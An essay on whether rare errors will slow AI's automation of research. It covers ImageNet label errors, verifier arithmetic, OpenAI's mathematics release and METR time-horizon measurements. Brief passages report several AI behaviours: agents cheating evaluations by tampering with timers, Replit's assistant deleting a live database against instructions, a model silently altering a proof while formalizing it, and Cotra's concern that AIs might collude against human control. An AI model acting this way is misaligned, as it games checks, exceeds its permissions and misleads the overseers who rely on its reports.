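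Wrong labels are concentrated among the photographs that programs find hardest, which is where someone would naturally look for the long tail of image recognition. Guo ran 66 programs on the validation set and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several things, any of which a program might reasonably name.

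Only 204 photographs, or 0.4% of the set, had a correct label, showed a single kind of object and were still misclassified by all 66 programs. Each program fails on many more, because Guo counted only the photographs that every program got wrong.

The explanation is a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose a share π of all labels is wrong, a share f of all photographs defeats every program, and a share c of the wrongly labelled photographs does so. The share of wrong labels among the photographs that defeat every program is then

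θ = πc / f

Guo's figures imply that c is about 21%, while only about 1.7% of correctly labelled photographs are misclassified by every program. As programs improve, they get more of the correctly labelled photographs right, but a wrongly labelled one still counts as an error unless the program repeats the labelling mistake. Wrong labels therefore account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

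Researchers who build harder tests by collecting pictures that programs fail on can easily collect bad labels instead. In one such test, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the photographs from ImageNet have no correct answer among those the test accepts, according to the relabelling that Guo used. In another, ImageNet-A, one person who labelled a sample without seeing the official answers found about 10% of those answers wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-A's makers had people pick out the clear pictures from those the program had failed on, which probably helped.

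Bad labels explain only some of the remaining mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* found that nearly half of the best programs' supposed errors were not errors, but that 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. A program with an apparent error rate of 3% would therefore make obvious mistakes on about 1.2% of photographs, which is slightly less than two nines of reliability. Bad labels also don't explain the gap between people and programs on new photographs in 2020, because Shankar and colleagues checked the labels before comparing the two.

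The same problem affects the handwritten digit test that Vance used as an example of limited reliability. A commenter under *Humans are very reliable agents* argued that 99.9% on that test is "pretty much 100%", because many of the remaining digits are ambiguous or mislabelled. A test with bad labels cannot show whether a program is as reliable as a task like driving requires, so developers have to measure that another way.

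### Simple tasks that programs still fail

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tested vision-language models on visual tasks other than naming objects. Its 388 questions need little language or knowledge, and include following a line through a tangle and finding two identical shapes. Adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, about 20 points below six-year-old children in a small pilot study. The same model had scored 92.8% on a test of university-level questions with pictures.

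People got every question right when counting blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional stack, while the best model got 20.5% right, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. But Gemini got 83.3% right when tracing lines through crossings, while most other models got none right.

Models improved quickly after that. By June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects test results, listed a BabyVision score of 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This result calls for caution because the site listed only four models and some of BabyVision's creators work at Moonshot. The creators had also collected 1,400 similar questions for training, and Moonshot may have used these or others like them. Even if the score reflects general skill, the model made about five times as many mistakes as adults.

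Other tests found similar results. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in three countries, and even the best models struggled with tasks that involve imagining objects rotating or completing patterns of shapes. *KidVis* (2026) used ten kinds of child-level visual task and also found a large gap between models and people. Making models bigger did not reliably narrow the gap.

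Counting blocks is an ordinary task for a child. A model that fails such questions half the time is below human level on ordinary cases, so its failures are evidence against premise 1 and have little bearing on premise 2. The history of image recognition supports the argument from rare errors only if "image recognition" means naming what a picture shows.

For that narrower task, the stall began in 2012 or 2015, depending on whether programs are compared with untrained or trained people. It continued in 2020, when trained people still did better on new photographs, and had mostly ended for digital distortions by 2025. It therefore lasted between five and thirteen years, excluding deliberately altered pictures. But the failures in those years mostly involved ordinary new photographs, blur and noise, none of which is rare. Broader training data removed much of the problem, as it did in speech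 recognition.

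## Whether errors in research matter as they do in driving

Research has plenty of rare situations, but Premise 3 is a stronger claim than that. A chemist may find that her result depends on which supplier sold her the solvent, and a programmer may lose a week to a bug that appears only in leap years. Rare situations delayed driverless cars largely because one mistake on the road can kill somebody. They would delay AI researchers in the same way only if rare mistakes in research were about as harmful and as hard to undo.

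### The two tasks compared

| Feature | Driving | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | Sometimes a death | Usually wasted time and money |
| Chance to try again | None after a crash | Usually, if another attempt is affordable |
| Time to decide | Often less than a second | Days or months |
| Quality of checking | A crash is obvious, but only afterwards | Anything from a near-perfect check to a matter of opinion |
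| Need for real-world data | High | None for a proof, high for a drug trial |
| Human reliability | About one death per 100 million miles | Much lower, with no single measure |

Most of these differences make mistakes less serious in research than in driving. Above all, a researcher can throw away a failed attempt and start again. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave a model roughly 4,000 mathematical problems and published 372 families of related results. If each family stands for one problem, the model produced results worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. A taxi firm could not operate if its cars completed only 9% of their trips, but OpenAI lost only computing time on the other 3,600 or so problems.

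Researchers can also take months to check a result before releasing it, while a car must respond to an object in the road immediately. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underpins much of physics, exists in the strict sense mathematicians require. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced it is correct.

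Narayanan thinks that how much harm errors do explains a good deal about where AI agents already work. He told Asterisk in April 2025 that tools for writing research reports were more useful than agents that shop online, because they produce text instead of taking costly actions. Some research is more like driving, however. A drug trial can injure its volunteers, and a laboratory that lets a virus escape can't undo the mistake by repeating the experiment.

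### What a good check can do

Throwing away the bad attempts requires knowing which ones are bad. A *verifier* is any check that accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as a software test, a proof checker or a reviewer. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 attempts and 600 are right. If a verifier accepts all the right attempts and 5% of the 400 wrong ones, 20 of the 620 accepted attempts are wrong, or about 3%. If it instead accepts half of the wrong ones, 200 of the 800 accepted attempts are wrong, or 25%.

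In general, if a share p of attempts is right, and the verifier accepts all of those and a share f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted work that is wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Attempts that are right | Verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong attempts | Accepts 5% | Accepts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 60% | 0.07% | 3% | 25% |
| 5% | 2% | 49% | 90% |

Even an AI that is nearly always wrong can produce reliable work if an excellent verifier checks its answers, but with a mediocre verifier, the accepted work gets much worse as the problems get harder.

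Repeated attempts can make success very likely with little extra work. If each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of being right and the verifier is perfect, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one right answer, 90 give 99%, and 135 give 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the chance of failure takes another 45 attempts. In the long-tail model of driving, each tenfold cut in the error rate multiplied the total amount of data needed by 100 or more.

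By the same arithmetic, repeated attempts make an imperfect verifier more likely to accept a wrong answer. If an AI cannot solve a problem at all and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, 45 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one is accepted. Suppose the AI that was right 600 times in 1,000 always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, 3% of its accepted answers are wrong. If it retries each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, that share rises to 40%.

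Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that imperfect tests limit how accurate a weaker model can become through retries, however much computing power they use. They used programming exercises with automatic tests that check only part of what a program should do. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of retries could make them as accurate as a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

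Without an automatic test, a person or program has to pick out the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that with enough attempts, models produced at least one right answer to nearly every problem in a set, but the usual methods for choosing among the answers stopped improving before 100 attempts. Those models are now old, and better ones will choose more accurately, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

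### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Only part of the mathematical research that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 had a strong verifier. About 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

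OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that one contained a wrong sign that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, making changes that ranged from repairing proofs to updating a citation. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit.

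Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, but the true error rate is probably higher, because hardly anyone had had time to read them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the results without Lean proofs. The manuscripts will take a while to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one mathematician found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

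Unclear writing makes errors harder to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. She then asked ChatGPT about the results, and it called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination". Asking a second AI did not settle whether the paper or ChatGPT was wrong.

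OpenAI handled an earlier, much smaller set of results differently. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it helped write the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The large release therefore reflects a choice about how much to check before publishing, as well as the model's reliability.

Even a Lean proof leaves some room for error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that it verifies the formal argument, while people read the written one. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and produced a valid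 proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might trust the faulty written version.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The mismatch still matters to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper, because the computer may never have checked that step.

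Machine-checked proofs can also be hard to learn from. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) analysed 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. In 40% of the proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer overall, compared with 13% in mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

### How reliable human researchers are

An AI that does research has to match human researchers, who often make mistakes, so the standard it must meet is much lower than a driverless car's.

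A calculation shows how false findings can become common in science. Many experimental fields count a result as a finding if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This rule works like a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong ideas. Suppose a tenth of the ideas scientists test are right, and experiments detect four-fifths of those. Out of 1,000 ideas, 80 right ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so 36% of the findings are false. The figure of a tenth is only an assumption, but the calculation helps explain why teams that repeat published experiments in psychology and cancer biology have often failed to get the original result.

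Journals also miss errors that are easy to check. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to papers that do not exist. According to Retraction Watch, they found such references in one in 2,828 papers from 2023 and one in 277 from early 2026. The rise began around when AI writing tools became popular, so the later figure probably includes many AI mistakes that people did not catch. R&D World reports that journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, none of them because of the invented references. Some of the flagged papers were clinical trials or reviews of medical evidence that could influence treatment.

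An error in a paper doesn't necessarily make its conclusion false. A 2024 study found that talking to an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. It passed review at the journal Science, won a prize and was cited 192 times before its authors reported inconsistencies in the data. They say the findings survive a new analysis, which would make the problem closer to a scrape in a car park than a crash.

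If human researchers make a serious mistake in one paper out of ten (an invented figure), they have one nine of reliability per paper. Human drivers have about eight nines per mile, counting only deaths. Papers and miles are very different units, but an AI researcher would have far fewer nines to gain before matching people. Even if each nine took as long as it did in driving, the stall would be much shorter.

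The comparison should include the institutions around researchers, just as the safety of human driving includes the effect of airbags and crash barriers. Reviewers reject some bad papers, and rival laboratories fail to reproduce the results of others. A false result that many people rely on tends to cause noticeable problems eventually. These institutions developed to handle the amount of work that people can produce. If AI makes mistakes at the same rate as people but writes a hundred times as many papers, reviewers will have a hundred times as many mistakes to find.

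### Mistakes that slip through

A failed experiment does little damage only when people know that it failed. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts invalidated three papers, because two of them built on the first. Somebody noticed the error within a day. If nobody had noticed for a year, other researchers might have used all three papers, and much more work would have needed repair.

AI systems do not reliably detect errors in their own work. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, made up of ten unpublished research problems. They found that AI systems gave confident proofs for all ten, but experts found only two of them correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also tried the problems with an unreleased model. It said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish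 without expert review, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one answer the company had been confident in was wrong.

Asking a model for several attempts and taking the most common answer helps only if the attempts fail on different questions. If each attempt is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of eleven about 99%. But if every attempt gets the same 5% of questions wrong, voting cannot bring the error rate below 5%. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. An AI reviewer built on that model may make them too.

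Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised the more worrying possibility in her exchange with Narayanan that AI systems might cooperate to undermine human control if they share goals that people do not want them to have. People could not then simply rely on some AIs to keep the others in check.

A long project can also depend on one early decision. Suppose a team spends a year testing whether a training method makes an AI honest, and measures honesty with questions whose answers are easy to look up. The AI may have learned to be truthful only when somebody can catch it lying. The team can keep repeating its experiments and getting the same encouraging result, because every repetition uses the same poor measure.

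A particularly difficult question of this kind in alignment research is whether a method that works on today's AI will work on a much more capable system. As with Yudkowsky's dragon, nobody can test this directly until the more capable system exists, and past successes provide limited evidence. If a method had worked on five successive generations of AI, and each generation were an independent trial with the same chance of failure, the five successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 45%. The real evidence is weaker in one respect, because the next generation may differ from the earlier ones in a way that makes the method fail. But researchers who understand why a method works can learn more from five successes than this calculation implies.

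When there is no good way to verify an answer, a mistake in research is similar to a mistake in driving, because people may act on the answer only once. But these mistakes need not be rare. People could miss the errors of an AI that is wrong in a third of ordinary cases as easily as those of an AI that is wrong in a thousandth of strange ones.

### Learning from real failures

Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether other AI systems, like driverless cars, must meet odd situations in real use before they can learn from them.

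Narayanan thought errors in research would usually matter as they do in driving. AI can learn to handle unusual cases, so he did not expect engineers to write code for every one forever, but he thought much of the learning would have to happen inside real organisations doing real work. This limits how fast AI can improve, because developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want an AI to practise on them while it is still making mistakes.

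Cotra thought that AI might learn most of what it needs for a job from other tasks. An AI that had practised ten million times on video games might then need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's or machine learning engineer's work, instead of ten million. She used these numbers to illustrate what companies seemed to be attempting. In the long-tail model with s = 2, needing a thousandth of the data is equivalent to gaining one and a half nines of reliability.

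She also doubted that AI was highly capable and lacked only reliability. She thought it was already superhuman at some tasks but below human level at noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. If those skills reached human level, developers might not have to collect huge amounts of data to gain each additional nine of reliability. Narayanan conceded that closing the gap between ability and reliability might not take long, though he still thought it most likely would.

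He was also unsure that better reasoning could replace experience. He liked to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model, letting it choose first so he always won. When he asked why he was so good, the model might suggest that he could read robot minds. It did not recognize that players normally choose at the same time. One newer model noticed that he was choosing his moves to beat it but still mixed up whose turn it was.

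They agreed on what evidence would help. Narayanan said that good transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count strongly against his speed limit. The most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a laboratory.

OpenAI's mathematics does not settle the question, because a proof needs no data from the outside world. Machine learning research falls between mathematics and driving. It uses experiments, but an AI company can run many of them on its own computers, and a failed training run seldom hurts anyone outside the company. Cotra worried that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, in which case little of Narayanan's speed limit would apply. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he expected much of the learning to require using AI in the world.

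### Four kinds of research

Premise 3 is weakest in formal mathematics. Once people agree on a formal statement, the proof checker Lean can reject almost every bad proof, and an AI can try again as often as its owner can afford. People still need to check for mistakes in the choice of statement and the written explanation, but they can concentrate on those. An AI could therefore be useful in this field long before most of its attempts are right.

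In engineering, how much an error matters depends on whether tests catch it. If a program is meant to make training faster, researchers can measure within hours whether it does. The tests may still miss a bug that corrupts one result in a thousand. Karpathy's march of nines applies less to an experiment that researchers can run again than to software that many people rely on.

Empirical research, such as biology and much of machine learning, has slower and noisier checks. AI systems doing this research will sometimes have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and some will have to learn from odd cases that no simulation contains. But human researchers face the same delays and publish many false findings. Rare errors could therefore delay full automation of this work for longer than they keep AI below the human standard.

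Conceptual research includes deciding which problem matters, what a measurement means and whether an argument about future AI is sound. The usual check is the judgement of other researchers, who may miss the same errors. In one respect, premise 3 is most plausible here, because some errors could persist for years. But during those years researchers might believe that an AI had become reliable simply because they had no way to see its mistakes. During the stall in driving, by contrast, engineers could see from crashes and wrong turns that the work was unfinished.

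## How reliable AI systems are on research tasks

By late 2026, several groups had measured how often AI systems fail at research and the programming that supports it. Many of the failures they found were on ordinary cases, whereas the argument from rare errors assumes that AI does ordinary research about as well as a person and fails mainly on odd cases.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. The AI usually works several times faster.

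METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

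The AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a *logistic curve*, which has the shape of a stretched S, to show how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes 80%, is h / 4^(1/b).

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart, as the table shows for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relays METR's figures for the OpenAI models. The 50% figure for Mythos appears in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus), and the 80% figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam).

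| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | about 4 h |

GPT-5's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete at a given success rate, is five and a half times as long at 50% success as at 80%. Even 80% is a low standard. If 90% reliability is one nine and 99% is two, then 80% is only 0.7 of a nine and 50% is 0.3. Self-driving cars took years to improve their reliability far beyond 80%.

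Extending the curve gives a rough estimate of GPT-5's horizons at higher success rates. Its two horizons imply that b is about 0.8, which would put its 90% horizon at about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would shorten the horizon about seventeenfold.

Nobody has measured AI time horizons at very high success rates, however. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, which have followed very similar trends. If so, AI would take longer to handle tasks of a given length at a higher success rate, but its progress would not be slower. Marcus, a longstanding critic of current AI methods, objects that there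 are no data at 95% or 99%. METR's expectation is reasonable, but it extrapolates from only two success rates. Going from 50% to 80% success cuts the failure rate by a factor of 2.5, while going from 80% to 99% cuts it by a factor of 20.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the extended curve. Fithian analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

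The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 lie in this flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. The flat stretch also suggests that breaking work into shorter pieces may not make an AI much more reliable. If a half-hour job is cut into five-minute jobs, the AI may fail at each of them nearly as often as at the whole job.

### Tasks that an AI never completes

A success rate of 50% could mean that an AI has an even chance of succeeding at every task, or that it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the others. METR found a mixture of the two on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, about two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never completed.

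These failures come from a lack of ability rather than occasional lapses, just as a translator who knows no Finnish will fail with every letter written in Finnish, however careful she is. More attempts would help GPT-5 with the third of tasks on which its results were mixed, provided somebody could recognise the successful attempts, but not with tasks it cannot do at all.

Six successes in a row are also weak evidence that an AI is reliable at a particular task. An AI that fails 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

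METR's time horizon does not compare an AI's reliability with a person's. METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts, so people who gave up or got the wrong answer don't affect it. If people also fail at some two-hour tasks, an AI that completes half of them may be closer to human reliability than it appears. A fair comparison would need the human success rate at each task length.

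The human completion times used to measure task length may also make AI look better than it is. METR's testers are new to each project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, by up to ten times according to the technology writer Naam. A task rated at 16 hours might then take an experienced employee as little as 1.6 hours.

### The limits of METR's tasks

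METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. It estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but even that estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not tell where its ability ended. David Rein, a METR researcher, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

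Small scoring decisions can also change a long horizon considerably. Suppose an AI succeeds at half of its 16-hour tasks, and its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's. If reviewers accepted a few more of its attempts, raising its success rate on those tasks to 60%, its horizon would rise from 16 hours to about 26.

AI agents sometimes cheat. For example, an agent told to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious attempts, and several people then decide how to score them.

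METR's estimates for older models have changed too. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Lee gave it as about 3 hours in April 2026, after METR enlarged its set of tasks. For o3, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, gives about 110 minutes instead of 92. Differences of this size matter little over a period in which horizons grew from seconds to hours, but they do matter when comparing two models released a few months apart.

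The larger problem for judging research is METR's choice of tasks. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the method, stresses several limits that METR acknowledges. A computer scores every task automatically, so the tasks seldom require judgement about what is worth doing. No task involves working with other agents, and mistakes count against the AI in very few of them, so it can break something, repair it and still get full marks. Mistakes that can be repaired are acceptable in much research, but the time horizon is therefore a poor guide to the rare, serious errors that have delayed self-driving cars.

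The measurements track a large improvement in programming, which is a big part of AI research, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. But METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Code can pass every test and still be so tangled that nobody wants to build on it. METR has seen similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

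### Consistency, rewording and severity

A time horizon combines what an AI can do with how dependably it does it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure dependability separately. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general tasks, which involved searching the web, working with files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. None of these are research tasks, though a research assistant also searches the web and works with files.

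The team ran each task five times under identical conditions to measure *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score is (2p − 1)². Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. An AI judge looked for rule violations, such as charging a customer the wrong amount.

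| Quality | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Same success rate after rewording | Varies widely, with modest improvement in the latest models |
| Coping with faulty tools | Near the maximum for most models |
| Confidence that matches the success rate | Clear improvement |
| More confidence in successes than in failures | Better in customer service, no better on general tasks |
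| Following the rules | Far fewer violations in the latest models, most of them mild or moderate |

Rabanser and colleagues combined every measure except rule-following into an overall reliability score. Across models released over two years, the score rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on general tasks, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from one attempt to the next because they have more ways to solve a problem.

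The best evidence that reliability improves more slowly than average accuracy comes from a reliability score that deliberately excludes how often an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent always completes the same half of its tasks, and its successor always completes the same nine tenths. Both are perfectly consistent, although the successor fails only a fifth as often. Failures can therefore fall sharply while the reliability score stays flat. The reliability and accuracy scales also measure different things, so a ten-point gain on one is not obviously smaller than a twenty-point gain on the other.

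For research, some of these qualities matter more than others. A mathematician would not mind an agent trying a different approach each time, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied methods can be desirable in open-ended creative work. An agent that is equally confident in its good and bad results causes more trouble, because somebody has to check all of them. The researchers think an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful to somebody who checks its work, but could be too unreliable to work alone.

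Average scores also don't show how bad the worst failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Replit's AI programming assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A similar mistake in a laboratory could destroy a year of measurements.

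The survey also warns against judging a team of agents by multiplying their success rates. If a project needs ten agents to succeed and each does so 95% of the time, the project succeeds about 60% of the time if they fail independently, but 95% of the time if they all fail on the same occasions. Copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes, so a team of them may succeed well over 60% of the time.

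### Agents on real research problems

METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteer researchers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models the highly optimised March 2026 version and let each spend up to $10,000 per run.

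GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise.

For comparison, METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then calculated the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model, though METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

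The models' low success rate does not by itself show that they are worse than people, because the volunteers also said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. Improvement per dollar is the better measure, and by that measure the best models could compete with people only on small budgets. Most of the shortfall came from finding too few improvements, which a rare disastrous mistake would not explain.

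Speedrun results can be checked with a clock. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

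Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, suggests that AI's judgement has lagged behind its programming because judgement is harder to train. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises and gets a reward when it succeeds. This works well when a program can check each answer within seconds. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Some of METR's other measures kept growing exponentially, so models are improving quickly at tasks that suit this training.

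Designing tests is ordinary work at METR, so this failure is not in the long tail of rare cases. It is evidence against premise 1 (that AI matches people early on ordinary cases), at least for research that depends on judgement, such as conceptual research.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a similar shortfall when it tried six models on tasks it actually needed done (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability.

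### What AI companies report about their own work

OpenAI and Google have published their own figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside the companies. Naam used them to estimate 80% horizons for real work (the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time), and got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some failures may have come from ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks or broken tools.

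These horizons are far shorter than those predicted from benchmark scores. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five extra points on the Epoch index. Extending that pattern to the latest models gives horizons of roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own staff already know it. Naam allows that this difference might account for a factor of ten, which would leave a factor of three or four. Unclear goals and unfamiliar tools could plausibly explain much of the rest, since METR's tasks largely exclude both.

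Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating from METR's results would suggest. He takes this as evidence that AI is improving slowly at real work. But the figures could understate the improvement, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI. When a better model arrives, they may give it harder tasks of the same length and see the same success rate. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would distinguish between the two explanations.

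METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and published a report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly served as a research assistant while people stayed in control.

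Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. It also describes the newest model, while the 1.9 figure covers a year in which employees mostly used weaker ones. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

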